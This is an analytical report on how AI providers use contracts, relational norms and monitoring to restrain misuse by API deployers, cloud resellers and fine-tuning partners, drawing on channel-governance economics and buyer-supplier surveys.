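# Contracts, relational norms and monitoring in how AI developers govern API customers and fine-tuning partners

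## Providers, deployers and resellers: the chain and the ways it is misused

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell other businesses access to those models through an API. The API lets the buyer's software send requests to a model running on the seller's or a cloud platform's computers and receive its answers. Buyers use this access to build products such as customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and talking toys. The provider is the company that develops the model and sells access to it. A deployer is a business that builds a product on the model and offers it to others. An intermediary is any party between the provider and the end user, including a deployer.

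The provider is responsible for a model that reaches people through many businesses it does not run. Microsoft's service for selling OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late that year, according to Williams, Schuett and Anderljung's *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025).

European law spreads responsibility along the chain. Under the EU's AI Act, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system counts as its provider, and the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective components and software liable without proof of fault. Contracts tend to push responsibility back down the chain. Under the rules in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, for example, Amazon Web Services holds its customers responsible for whatever they and their end users put into a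 model and get out of it. Neither statute nor contract gives any participant control of the whole chain, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out.

Providers try to make up for this with written terms, the expectations that develop in a continuing relationship, and monitoring. It is an open question which mix of these prevents misuse by each kind of intermediary. The answer depends largely on what each party can see, whom it can turn away and what it earns.

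### Who sees the requests, who can refuse them, who earns

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, offers merchants an AI assistant named Sidekick. On Google Cloud's page for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a Shopify director credits the assistant's reach to Claude and Google's AI platform together. A merchant's question therefore passes from Shopify through Google's platform to Anthropic's model. Some chains are shorter because the deployer buys directly from the provider, and others are longer because they include several deployers in a row. One firm can also hold several positions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot, so OpenAI sells to businesses it also competes with.

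In a direct sale, the provider runs the model and can look at what passes through it. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies, and these may contain customers' prompts and the model's responses. OpenAI can approve customers to keep their content out of the logs, but those customers must then make sure that their own users follow its rules. So even in a direct sale, what the provider can see depends on its agreement with the customer. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention from business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a system to spot patterns of misuse without keeping the data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

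Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other companies' models to their own cloud customers, and a model's developer may never see a request. Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling models, stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days. Staff at Amazon, not Anthropic, may read what Amazon's automated filters flag, and Amazon does not pass the content on. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers make human review a condition of access to their models, and Amazon does the reviewing on their behalf.

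On Microsoft's Azure cloud, who monitors customers depends on the model. Microsoft does not share prompts to the OpenAI models it sells there with OpenAI, and its own employees review flagged samples. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that for Claude on the same platform, Anthropic operates the service and reviews flagged content, while the customer only pays through Microsoft's marketplace. Google sells one version of Claude that it manages and another that Anthropic manages. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google Cloud also requires customers to let it share their prompts and responses with Anthropic. Knowing the model is therefore not enough to tell who monitors a deployer, since a deployer that Anthropic could observe on one cloud would be visible only to Amazon on another.

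The company that holds the customer's account usually has the power to refuse service. AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock for breaking the rules or not answering its questions, and Google can suspend or terminate access to its cloud services. The model provider has less direct control over these customers. It sets conditions that the platform must apply, and it may reserve particular decisions for itself. For example, Anthropic decides which Bedrock customers may use Claude models without data retention when those models normally require it.

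Providers buy computing power from the cloud platforms that resell their models, and the platforms take a share of what the providers earn. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows that it owes at least $269 billion for computing power to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (PYMNTS) relays a report by The Information, based on people familiar with Anthropic's finances, that Amazon has received roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon, meaning what remains after the cost of running the models there. Under an amended agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap (OpenAI, *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*). Provider and platform therefore both gain when a deployer's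 traffic grows. They earn as much from a fraudster's request as from any other, and both lose money if they cut off a large customer.

The deployer, further along the chain, knows who its users are, writes the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and decides whether to check ages or block an abusive account. The provider usually sees only requests made under the deployer's name. The deployer pays for the model out of what it earns from its users through subscriptions, advertising or product sales. Deployers adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that they are often smaller and less technically able than the companies that develop models.

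Some deployers go beyond giving the model instructions and change the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a customer's own data, such as a hospital's notes or a law firm's contracts, and a fine-tuning partner is a business that does this with a provider's model. The partner brings knowledge that the provider lacks but, according to Williams and colleagues, may also raise the model's dangerous abilities or weaken its safeguards, on purpose or by accident. The provider may be unable to see any of this. When a business fine-tunes an OpenAI model on Azure, only that business can use the resulting copy, and OpenAI cannot see the training data or the later requests.

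The end user sees one conversation and has little power over the rest of the chain except to stop using the product. But the user knows best what the answers are for, and those upstream may never learn this.

### Four routes to misuse

Misuse is use of a model that breaks the provider's rules and harms or endangers someone. A deployer may misuse the model deliberately or allow misuse through carelessness. Misuse can also come from the deployer's users or through resale, so the party at fault varies.

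In the first kind of misuse, the deployer breaks the rules deliberately. For example, a company opens an account for what it describes as a marketing assistant, then uses the model to write thousands of affectionate messages to lonely people and asks them for money. Reminding the company of the rules would achieve nothing, because the scam is its business.

A second company sells a homework helper for children. It has agreed to filter sexual content and to test the product before release. Nobody at the company wants a child to come to harm, but the filter slows the app down and testing costs money, so the company releases the app without either.

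End users can misuse a product whose maker has done nothing wrong. For example, a hotel chain runs a booking chatbot with sensible safeguards, and a guest finds a prompt that gets it to write convincing emails in a bank's name, which he sends to strangers. The hotel loses a little money on the extra traffic and may not notice. If it does notice but leaves the vulnerability open because fixing it would take a week's work, the case begins to resemble that of the homework app.

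In the last case, a software firm with a legitimate account sells its spare access at a discount. It passes requests through its account for anyone who pays, including buyers in countries where the provider does not sell, and the provider sees only the software firm. This resale of genuine access through channels the provider has not authorised is a gray market. Some of the buyers are students looking for a bargain, while others buy through the firm because the provider would have turned them away.

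When a provider's filters flag a run of harmful requests under one account, the account may belong to a criminal, a careless firm, an honest firm with one bad user among ten thousand, or a reseller. The right response differs in each case. Closing the account stops a criminal's scam at once, but if the account belongs to a hotel, it cuts off thousands of guests because of one man's emails.

### The three controls and their history

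Manufacturers faced a version of this problem long before AI. Carmakers sell through dealers, soft-drink companies through bottlers, and restaurant chains through franchisees, in arrangements that marketing researchers call channels. A manufacturer's sales and reputation depend on these independent firms, but it cannot give them orders as it could its employees, and it cannot watch every shop. Researchers have therefore spent decades studying how one firm can restrain another, and their work bears on AI providers because they are in a similar position with their deployers. Boulay's review of research on marketing channels starts from contracts and norms as the two key mechanisms. Monitoring is the third control, and *Opportunism in Interfirm Relationships* (Wathne and Heide, 2000) gives it a central place.

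All three are meant to restrain opportunism, which the economist Oliver Williamson defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". The guile separates it from ordinary hard bargaining. Here, opportunism means breaking or evading the letter or spirit of an agreement for gain, whether by acting or by failing to act. Wathne and Heide distinguish the active form, such as a distributor selling in a territory that its contract closes to it, from the passive form, such as a retailer taking a manufacturer's payment to display its posters and never putting them up. The scammer and the reseller above are active opportunists, and the homework company is a passive one. The definition excludes honest misunderstandings. It also excludes a partner who damages a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it in good faith, though the danger to others may be just as great. The hotel guest has no agreement with the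 provider and at most one with the hotel, so his misuse need not involve opportunism by an intermediary.

Formal terms are written rules that a party could in principle enforce: contracts, usage policies, licences and the penalties attached to them. A clause forbidding resale of access is a formal term, as is the provider's right to close the account.

Relational norms are shared, mostly unwritten expectations about how partners treat each other, and they hold because both sides value continued dealing. Drawing on the legal scholar Ian Macneil, Wathne and Heide single out the expectations that partners will share benefits and burdens and that the stronger one will not use all its power. They add flexibility when circumstances change. Candour matters as much between a provider and a deployer. A deployer that tells its provider about a strange pattern of requests, although no clause requires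 it to, is following a relational norm, and so is a provider that then gives the deployer a week to fix the problem before suspending its account.

Firms can monitor a partner's behaviour or its output. A franchisor monitors behaviour when its inspector visits the kitchen, and output when the inspector tastes the food. An AI provider monitors behaviour when it asks a deployer to show how it verifies ages, and output when it scans the answers that the model gives under the deployer's account. Firms also screen partners before dealing with them. For an AI provider, this screening is the know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do with the model.

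Providers and deployers can each act opportunistically toward the other. In the late 1980s Taco Bell introduced small stands with limited menus, and its franchisees, who had invested in full restaurants, feared that the stands would take their customers. No contract forbade the move, but Wathne and Heide count it as opportunism because it went against what both sides had expected when the franchisees invested. A provider that launches its own version of a customer's product puts that customer in a similar position, especially if the customer has built its software around the provider's tools. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how model providers can lock in downstream businesses by bundling such tools with their models. A deployer that expects this treatment has less reason to be candid with its provider.

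The settings differ in who is harmed. Wathne and Heide find that opportunism harms the parties to the arrangement: the manufacturer pays for extra supervision, honest distributors lose sales to the one who poaches in their territory, and the cheat may also lose in the long run as the business suffers. The manufacturer has strong reason to care because much of the loss is its own. In the invented case, the people who sent money to the scammer have no contract with the provider, the platform or the deployer, and all three companies earned something from the messages. The provider therefore has less motive to pay for prevention when the harm falls on outsiders.

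The contrast is one of degree. Misconduct in distribution channels can also hurt outsiders, and Wathne and Heide's cases include doctors who sent patients for unnecessary scans. Misuse of an AI model can also hurt its provider, through a lawsuit, new regulation or a damaged reputation, if someone traces the harm to the model. Distributors who lose money to a poaching distributor complain to the manufacturer, but a person who receives a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

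## Theory: when contracts, repeated dealing and inspection deter a breach

Business people often keep agreements that no court would enforce, and they also ignore enforceable clauses. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reports both habits from interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly from manufacturers with plants in Wisconsin. A buyer would send an order with its own terms on the back, the seller would reply with a form carrying different terms, and hardly anyone read the other side's small print. One packaging manufacturer checked samples of its past orders and found that 75 per cent of those from 1953, and about 60 per cent of those from 1956, had produced no agreed terms or no binding contract.

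Firms rarely consulted the written contract when something went wrong, either. The law entitled a seller to its lost profit if a customer cancelled, but all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to be free to cancel and pay only the seller's major expenses. None of the purchasing agents and sales managers he asked about lawsuits had been involved in a case that went through trial. One purchasing agent told him that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you ever hope to do business again.

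That hope did much of what lawyers expect contracts to do. A seller that delivered late could lose the next order, and some large buyers graded their suppliers on report cards sent to the suppliers' top managers. Purchasing agents traded stories about bad suppliers at association meetings. Salesmen and buyers had often known each other for years, and they widely accepted that people should honour their commitments and stand behind their products.

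These firms could usually tell whether the other side had kept its word, because a buyer can test most manufactured goods. An AI provider cannot test a deployer's age checks so easily, and it may never see the conversations in which the checks fail. Informal penalties don't work if nobody notices the breach. Macaulay also warned that his sample, which was weighted toward machinery makers, might be considerably biased.

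Firms did turn to the law once they no longer expected to do business together. Macaulay thought the contract cases that most often reached the appeal courts came from dealers whose franchises a manufacturer had cancelled. A car dealer who would never receive another new Plymouth still had a showroom lease and tools that fitted no other make, so he had little reason to avoid a quarrel. Within firms, sales departments saw contracts as one more obstacle to a sale, while financial controllers wanted them. At AI providers, the staff who sign up customers and the staff who police them probably disagree in a similar way, and the outcome will affect how strictly the provider treats a large account.

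Macneil's *Essays on the Nature of Contract* (1979) places contracts on a spectrum from discrete transactions to ongoing relations. In his example of a discrete transaction, two strangers meet at noon, agree on the sale of a horse for ten dollars, and expect never to see each other again after sundown. His modern example is buying petrol in a town one does not expect to revisit, and he notes that drivers sometimes leave without paying. In ongoing relations, such as franchises and family businesses, the partners share burdens instead of dividing them precisely, exchange things that are hard to measure, and expect trouble as normal. They cannot settle the whole future in advance and do not try to.

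A deployer that opens an API account with a credit card is fairly similar to the petrol buyer, while a bank whose engineers spend a year building a product with a provider's staff is more like a franchisee. The same controls probably wouldn't suit both.

### Gaps in contracts and investments that tie firms together

Williamson explained that long contracts always leave gaps because people cannot foresee everything, and writing down even what they can foresee is expensive. In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979), he observed that if nobody were opportunistic, a single clause could fill every gap by having each side promise to behave responsibly whenever something unexpected came up. But some people would break such a promise, and it is too general for any court to enforce. A usage policy that forbids harmful use in broad terms has the same weakness.

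Gaps in a contract matter most when the parties have made specific investments, which lose much of their value outside the relationship. Examples are a plant built beside one customer's factory and the familiarity that two engineering teams gain with each other's methods. A buyer may start with many possible suppliers, but after such investments, the buyer and its supplier can replace each other only at a high cost. A deployer makes specific investments when it writes its instructions, tests and staff training around one provider's model.

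Williamson matched forms of control to kinds of dealing. For standard goods, each side's main protection is that it can go elsewhere, and ratings and other buyers' experience help. For occasional purchases that involve investments specific to the deal, he recommended a third party who can settle disputes, such as the architect on a building project. For frequent dealings that involve such investments, the two firms develop their own ways of adjusting terms over time, or one firm takes the activity over. Only frequent dealings repay the cost of setting up these arrangements. On this reasoning, a provider with thousands of small customers cannot afford a close relationship with each of them.

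Investment specific to one provider gives a deployer a reason to follow that provider's rules, since it could lose the value of what it has invested. It also leaves the deployer exposed if the provider raises prices or launches a competing product, as Taco Bell's franchisees were when the small stands arrived. A deployer that fears this can spread its work over several providers' models, which makes it safer but also means it has less to lose by breaking any one provider's rules.

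Williamson's scheme rests on his assumption that suppliers intend to stay in business, which let him set aside the special hazards of "fly-by-night firms". A reseller that opens accounts under one name after another is such a firm, so advice based on his scheme may not work on it.

### The compliance condition

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) modelled repeated dealing mathematically in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. They define a relational contract as an informal agreement sustained by the value of future dealings. A court can enforce only terms that the parties specified beforehand and that an outsider can verify afterwards. A relational contract can depend on things that only the two parties observe, but each must find it worth keeping, because nobody else will enforce it.

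In the model of Baker and colleagues, a maker produces a good for a buyer, which promises a bonus if the quality is high. If the buyer breaks its promise to save the bonus, the maker never enters another informal agreement with it, and the two deal on ordinary terms from then on. The buyer keeps its promise only if the bonus is no larger than the present value of what it would lose by dealing on those terms.

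The same reasoning applies to a deployer that is tempted to break a provider's rules, with two additions. The provider may not notice the breach, and if it does, it may impose a penalty as well as ending the relationship. Let g be the deployer's gain from the breach, p the chance that the provider detects it, and F the penalty. In each period, say a year, the deployer earns v while the relationship lasts and w after the provider ends it. A payment next year is worth δ times as much to the deployer as the same payment today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

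If the deployer complies, it earns v this year and v in every later year. The later profits are worth

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

If it breaks the rules once, it earns v + g this year. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and its future is still worth δv/(1 − δ). With probability p the provider catches it. It then pays F and earns only w in each later year, which is worth δw/(1 − δ). Getting caught therefore costs it F + δ(v − w)/(1 − δ). Multiplying this cost by the chance of paying it gives the condition under which the deployer complies:

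g ≤ p[F + δ(v − w)/(1 − δ)]

A deployer that plans to break the rules every year faces the same condition. Baker and colleagues assume that both sides see the outcome (p = 1) and that no court will punish a broken promise (F = 0), which gives their version for one party. Their 1/r, where r is the interest rate, equals δ/(1 − δ).

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. With δ = 0.9, each unit of yearly profit at risk is multiplied by δ/(1 − δ) = 9.

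| Deployer | v | w | F | p | Largest gain it resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large partner | 100 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 385 |
| Small app with near-equal rival models | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If caught in a breach, the large partner would lose 80 a year, worth 720 in total, and pay a penalty of 50. It has an even chance of being caught, so its expected loss is 385, and a smaller gain would not tempt it. The small app would lose 1 a year, worth 9 in total, and has a one in ten chance of being caught. Its expected loss is 0.9, so a gain of 1 would be enough to tempt it.

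Formal terms raise F, and monitoring raises p. A contract penalty of 50 would raise the largest gain the small app would resist from 0.9 to 5.9. Detecting half of all breaches instead of a tenth would raise it to 4.5 without the penalty and to 29.5 with it. The combined increase is far more than the sum of the separate ones because p multiplies both the penalty and the value of the relationship. If p is zero, neither a severe contract nor a valuable relationship deters a breach.

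A penalty deters a breach only if the provider would collect it. Macaulay's interviewees worried about the lawyers' fees and senior managers' time a lawsuit would take, and he noted that even a firm that wins may recover little. Suing the maker of a small app could easily cost a provider more than it would recover.

A good relationship raises v − w. If the small app earned 20 a year from the provider instead of 10, because of better prices or technical help, it would be deterred from a breach worth up to 9.9 even without a penalty. A lower w can also help the provider. If providers learned of each other's bans, much as Macaulay's purchasing agents heard about bad suppliers, a banned deployer would find it harder to move to a rival.

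The provider has little influence over δ, which depends on the deployer's patience and chances of survival. If δ is 0.5, losing one unit of profit every year counts for only one unit today, and the large partner resists breaches that would gain it up to 65 instead of 385. A start-up with a few months' cash left may therefore be a poor risk, even if it values its provider highly today.

Baker and colleagues show that ownership also affects how tempting it is to break a promise, because whoever owns the asset used in production keeps its product after a breach. If a partner's fine-tuned model runs on the provider's computers, the partner loses it when the account closes. If the partner held its own copy, w would be much closer to v.

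If the provider closes a reseller's account, the reseller can open another under a different name, at a cost k. It then keeps the relationship and, in practice, avoids the penalty, so it is deterred only from breaches worth up to pk to it. If a new account needs only a new email address and payment card, k is close to zero and even a high p deters little. If k is 2 and the provider catches half of all breaches, it deters only those worth up to 1.

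Identity checks raise k, because a banned reseller has to set up another company or pay someone to lend a name. If this costs 100, the same monitoring deters gains up to 50. The scammer from the previous section is in the same position as the reseller, because it has no honest business that a ban would end. But a software firm that resells spare access alongside a genuine product may prefer to stop reselling if a ban would also shut down the product, provided it cannot quietly re-register the product too.

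The condition describes a deployer that weighs costs against gains, so it does not cover a fine-tuning partner that damages a model's safeguards by accident. It also does not cover the hotel guest, who has little to fear from the hotel losing its account, although the provider can give the hotel a reason to fix its chatbot.

Conscience also matters. Williamson noted that the people who deal with a partner day to day may refuse to use a contract's wording to defeat its purpose. At the homework company, an engineer who will not release an app without its filter makes it harder for the company to commit the breach, whatever p and F are.

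### Whether contracts and norms help or hinder each other

F and v − w add up in the condition, so a penalty makes a relationship neither more nor less effective. Formal terms and relational norms can therefore affect each other only by changing something else, such as what counts as a breach, how much the relationship is worth, or what each side gets if it ends.

Written terms can help by making clear what counts as a breach. One lawyer told Macaulay that he was sick of hearing "We can trust old Max" when the problem was not honesty but reaching an agreement that both sides understood. For example, a deployer may sincerely believe that its rules on companionship apps for teenagers satisfy the provider, while the provider sees them as a serious violation. Each then has reason to think less of the other, even though neither has lied.

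Unclear rules also weaken deterrence among honest firms. Suppose that the provider catches half of the large partner's breaches, as before, but also mistakenly penalises it and cuts it off in one out of every ten years in which it complies. A breach now raises the partner's chance of punishment by only 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5. The relationship is also worth less to the partner, because it may end even if the partner complies. Under the condition, these two effects together reduce the largest gain the partner resists from 385 to about 162. Clear terms and a chance to explain before a suspension can recover part of this loss by reducing mistakes.

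Contract terms can also deter a breach early on, when the two firms have invested little in each other. A new partner might earn 25 a year from the provider when it could earn 20 elsewhere. With an even chance of detection and no penalty, it would not breach for a gain of up to 22.5. A penalty of 50 raises that limit to 47.5, and the penalty matters less as the relationship grows.

The opposite argument is that control suggests distrust. Some of the businessmen Macaulay interviewed objected that under a carefully planned contract the other side does only what it literally requires, and a cooperative venture becomes an antagonistic one. They also feared being held to the letter of the contract themselves, which would leave them less flexibility to settle matters as they arose. This is a risk for a provider that depends on its partners to report problems, because a partner treated as a suspect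 may still meet every written requirement but stop mentioning strange patterns of requests that it notices.

Williamson thought that less monitoring usually brings more opportunism, but that intense surveillance can make employees resentful, so that they do only what the rules require. He considered this reaction less likely between firms than between an employer and its staff. That seems right for a provider's automated filters, which few of a deployer's staff will ever notice, but it seems less likely to hold for an auditor who questions them in person.

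A good formal contract can also undermine an informal agreement by reducing what a party loses if it breaks that agreement. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies firms that reward good work partly through formal performance measures and partly through informal judgements. If the formal contract is effective enough, no informal agreement can survive alongside it, even one that would have produced the best possible result. Baker and colleagues explain in the working-paper version that a firm with nearly perfect formal measures loses almost nothing by breaking its informal promise, because it can fall back on those measures.

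An AI provider could create this problem for itself if, after the large partner breaks an informal understanding, it withdraws the partner's special treatment but keeps selling to it on standard terms. If the partner can still earn 90 a year on those terms, w rises from 20 to 90, and the largest gain from a breach that it would resist falls from 385 to 70. Even an excellent standard contract can therefore make the threat of ending the relationship much weaker. The provider can avoid this by reserving the right to refuse standard access as well, if the partner believes that the provider would give up the revenue.

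Better formal measures can have the opposite effect. In the same working paper, they sometimes increase the value of the continuing relationship, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its word and can make larger informal promises. The effect depends on whether the contract adds more to the value of the relationship or to the value of the fallback if trust breaks down. For example, a security standard supports the relationship if it lets a provider give a partner early access to new models that the partner would lose when trust breaks down, but not if every customer can get the same access by signing a form.

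Formal contracts may also make it easier for firms to adapt their relationship as events unfold. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy describe further work on this in a retrospective on twenty years of their research. Theory therefore does not settle whether formal terms and norms are substitutes or complements, so researchers have had to ask firms.

### When strangers bear the harm

All of this assumes that the provider wants to prevent the breach. Macneil explained why it may not. In his example, a hunter trades 15 pounds of meat for 30 pounds of a farmer's potatoes. Both are better off, but their society may not be, because such specialised hunting and farming may use up the game and exhaust the soil. Macneil complained that economists often commit the fallacy of measuring what a deal does for the two parties and then speaking of efficiency in society as a whole.

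Baker and colleagues' model also leaves out losses to third parties, because it defines the best relational contract as the one that maximises the two parties' total surplus. If a provider and a deployer both profit from misuse, their most profitable informal agreement may be one in which the provider does not check for it.

Suppose that a deployer gains 3 a year from letting fraudsters use its product, the provider earns 5 from their traffic, and strangers lose 100. Together the two companies gain 8. Stopping the fraud would cost the provider 6, made up of 1 for checks and 5 in lost earnings. If complaints and a damaged reputation cost it only 2 a year, it does better by letting the fraud continue. It may even prefer not to know about the fraud, since a company that has seen evidence finds it harder to explain why it did nothing. Its p is then zero, and the penalty in its contract has no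 effect.

Strong norms between the two companies can make this worse. The habits that Macaulay's businessmen valued, such as giving the other side time and settling matters quietly, also keep trouble out of sight. Williamson retells a story from the Napoleonic wars about an English manufacturer and a trading house in Germany that kept doing business even though French decrees punished the trade heavily. The manufacturer recognised the handwriting on the orders, which often lacked a full signature, and the payments never failed. Williamson uses the story to show how valuable trust between two firms can become, but that trust also helped them hide from the authorities. The same kind of trust could help a deployer and a provider hide fraud.

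Norms help strangers only if the provider loses something when strangers are harmed, because the provider then has a reason to act on what a deployer candidly tells it. Liability can supply this reason. If courts made the provider pay 10 of the 100 that strangers lose, the checks would be worth their cost of 6. Macaulay, for example, expected airlines to demand precise, enforceable promises from aircraft makers, because crashes bring lawsuits from victims' families and terrible publicity. He also describes a large utility that planned its purchases carefully with a lawyer because so many of its suppliers' workers had sued after being injured on its property.

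The utility aimed to shift the burden to its suppliers, and an AI provider could do the same by requiring deployers to cover its losses. This may work well if the deployer has money, because the liability then raises F for the company closest to the harm. If the deployer is a shell company, the provider is still liable but cannot recover anything, so it has a strong reason to check who its customers are. If the law let the provider escape liability by pointing to the contract, victims would be left with a worthless claim against the shell.

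Liability also depends on someone tracing the harm to a model, which victims can rarely do. An outside inspector does not need a victim's complaint to examine a sample of accounts and check whether the provider acted on the warnings it received. The compliance condition then applies to the provider itself. In the example, the provider saves 6 by not looking and loses 2, for a net gain of 4. If an inspector has a one-in-four chance of discovering the neglect each year, a penalty of 16 is enough to remove the gain.

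If the provider chooses and pays the inspector, the inspector's own v − w depends on keeping the provider happy, and an unwelcome finding could lose the inspector years of work. Williamson's architect can settle disputes between a builder and a client because both want a fair referee. In the fraud example, neither the provider nor the deployer wants one, and the strangers do not know that they need one.

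## Surveys of firms: do contracts and shared norms reduce opportunism?

Researchers most often study contracts and norms by surveying managers about the firms they deal with. In *Inter-organisational governance*, Roehrich, Selviaridis and colleagues (2019) reviewed 1,415 publications on how firms govern their dealings with one another, and put surveys at 42 per cent and case studies, the next most common method, at 15 per cent. On the whole, managers who share cooperative norms with a partner report less opportunism, but the results for contracts conflict. Almost none of the evidence concerns customers who accept standard terms on a website.

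### From questionnaire to coefficient

Heide and John's 1992 study of industrial buyers and suppliers became a model for later surveys of norms. Cimino's *The Relational Economics of Commercial Contract* (2015) reproduces its questions for lawyers. Managers rated statements about one relationship on a seven-point scale, from completely inaccurate to completely accurate. Some statements concerned flexibility, such as whether the two firms would renegotiate after a surprise instead of insisting on the original terms. Others covered whether each side expected to share information that might help the other, and whether the partners treated problems as joint responsibilities.

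Cannon, Achrol and Gundlach asked purchasing agents in a 2000 survey how far they had "specific, well-detailed agreements" with a supplier, so the score records the agent's impression of the contract, not its text. Researchers measure opportunism by asking about conduct such as distorting facts, cutting corners and breaking promises.

They then combine each manager's answers into scores and estimate an equation of roughly this form:

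O = a + b₁C + b₂N + b₃(C × N) + other factors

Here O is the partner's opportunism, C is how detailed the contract is, and N is the strength of shared norms. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average, where a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. If b₁ is negative, among firms with average norms, those with more detailed contracts report less opportunism.

Contracts and norms are complements if the coefficient b₃ is negative and substitutes if it is positive. Suppose that b₁ and b₃ are both −0.1. An extra standard deviation of contract detail then goes with 0.2 less opportunism where norms are one standard deviation stronger than average, and with no change in opportunism where norms are one standard deviation weaker than average.

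Researchers also use "complements" more loosely, for controls that firms tend to use together. This is a weaker finding, because two careful firms may write a long contract and also get on well even if neither the contract nor the relationship makes the other more useful.

### What the main surveys found

Heide and John asked why suppliers let buyers make some of their decisions, such as which component makers to use, even when the buyer had made investments specific to the relationship and was in the weaker position. They found that suppliers gave up this control when both sides expected flexibility, information sharing and solidarity. In the 60 cases where both the buyer and the supplier answered, their answers correlated positively.

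Heide and John measured control over decisions, not cheating. Their study shows that firms treat norms as protection against abuse, but it does not directly show that abuse is rarer where norms are strong. *Norms and Power in Marketing Relationships* questions how far the result generalises, because Heide and John looked at a strong buyer facing many small suppliers.

Research on hotels comes closer to measuring cheating. *Managing Marketing Relationships* (2000) gives the example of a chain hotel that falsifies or suppresses its monthly sales data. In a study published the same year, Brown, Dev and Lee surveyed American hotels and compared three restraints on such conduct: ownership by the chain, the hotel's brand-specific investments, and relational norms. Norms worked best, while heavy reliance on ownership or brand-specific investments could be associated with more opportunism.

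A later comparison of 49 brand-owned hotels with 247 owned by others also found more opportunism toward headquarters at the brand-owned ones, according to Hospitality Net's *Strategies for Successfully Managing Brand–Hotel Relationships*. Hotels cheated less where the brand could easily monitor their performance and could retaliate in kind.

The result on specific investments fits poorly with the compliance condition, under which a partner with more to lose should behave better. Perhaps a hotel owner who has paid for a chain's signs and reservation system feels trapped and tries to get some of the money back. A deployer that has built its software around one provider's tools could react the same way.

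Cannon and colleagues asked when contracts are enough on their own. They surveyed purchasing agents about how quickly prices, product features and technology changed in the market, how hard it was to judge the product and the supplier's performance, and how far the buyer and supplier had adapted to each other. In stable, simple dealings with few adaptations, detailed contracts alone were associated with better performance. Where uncertainty was high and the firms had adapted a great deal, stronger cooperative norms were associated with better performance, but more detailed contracts were not. Norms were also associated with better performance in the simple dealings, which Cannon and colleagues had not expected.

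In *Untangling Safeguard and Production Coordination Effects in Long-Term Buyer-Supplier Relationships*, Mesquita and Brush surveyed 239 suppliers and found that contracts and norms serve different purposes in different relationships. Where partners had made investments specific to the relationship and production was simple, these controls mainly protected the partners from each other and reduced haggling. Where production was complex but investments were not specific, they mainly helped the firms coordinate, for instance by scheduling orders and deliveries. Because contracts can improve performance through coordination alone, evidence of better performance is weak evidence that they prevent cheating.

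Poppo and Zenger's 2002 study of outsourced information services is the one researchers most often cite for the view that contracts and norms are complements, and Cimino reports that it favours this view for that industry. But the study measured how well the exchange performed, not how much either side cheated. Cimino also cites work by Badawi on franchising, where contracts and norms seemed better described as substitutes.

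Cavusgil, Deligonul and Zhang (2004) studied opportunism among manufacturers' foreign distributors. Like an AI provider with its customers, a manufacturer selling abroad cannot easily see what its distributor does and may have to rely on unfamiliar courts. Whether contracts reduced opportunism depended on how hostile the legal environment was.

Liu et al. (2009) found more support for contracts when they surveyed both firms in 225 pairs of Chinese manufacturers and distributors. Transactional controls, including contracts, restrained opportunism more effectively than relational controls, which did more for performance. Contracts and trust together curbed opportunism better than either did alone. Having answers from both sides makes this stronger evidence than most surveys provide.

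Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of uncertainty firms face. Carson, Madhok and Wu (2006) distinguished volatility, where conditions change quickly, from ambiguity, where it is hard to tell what the partner did or how well. They found that formal contracts held up under ambiguity but not volatility, while relational contracts held up under volatility but not ambiguity. That makes sense, because a written term goes out of date when conditions change, and goodwill gives little protection if a partner can cheat and blame bad luck.

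A larger analysis, Krishnan, Geyskens and Steenkamp's *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances*, does not fit this division. It combined 82 samples covering more than 15,000 alliances. Contracts worked best when the environment was moderately or highly uncertain and the partner's behaviour was fairly predictable. Trust worked best when the partner's behaviour was very uncertain and the environment was stable. The analysis measured alliance performance, whereas Carson and colleagues studied opportunism, so both results may be right. Neither gives a provider a dependable rule for choosing between a stricter contract and a closer relationship.

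### Combining the surveys

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually by averaging their correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that firms with more of a control report less opportunism. Hawkins, Knipper and Strutton (2006), in *Opportunism in Buyer-Supplier Relations*, found more than 500 candidate studies. The 31 that reported enough statistics to use yielded 83 correlations, ranging from −0.76 to 0.68.

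The table gives their averages. The other two columns are calculated from the correlations, and the last assumes that scores follow a bell curve. A factor unrelated to opportunism would show 50 per cent in the last column.

| Factor | Average correlation with opportunism | Share of the variation in opportunism it accounts for | Of relationships above the median on this factor, share also above the median in opportunism |
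|---|---|---|---|
| Relational norms | −0.287 | 8% | 41% |
| Dependence on the partner | 0.097 | 1% | 53% |
| Formal controls | 0.070 | 0.5% | 52% |
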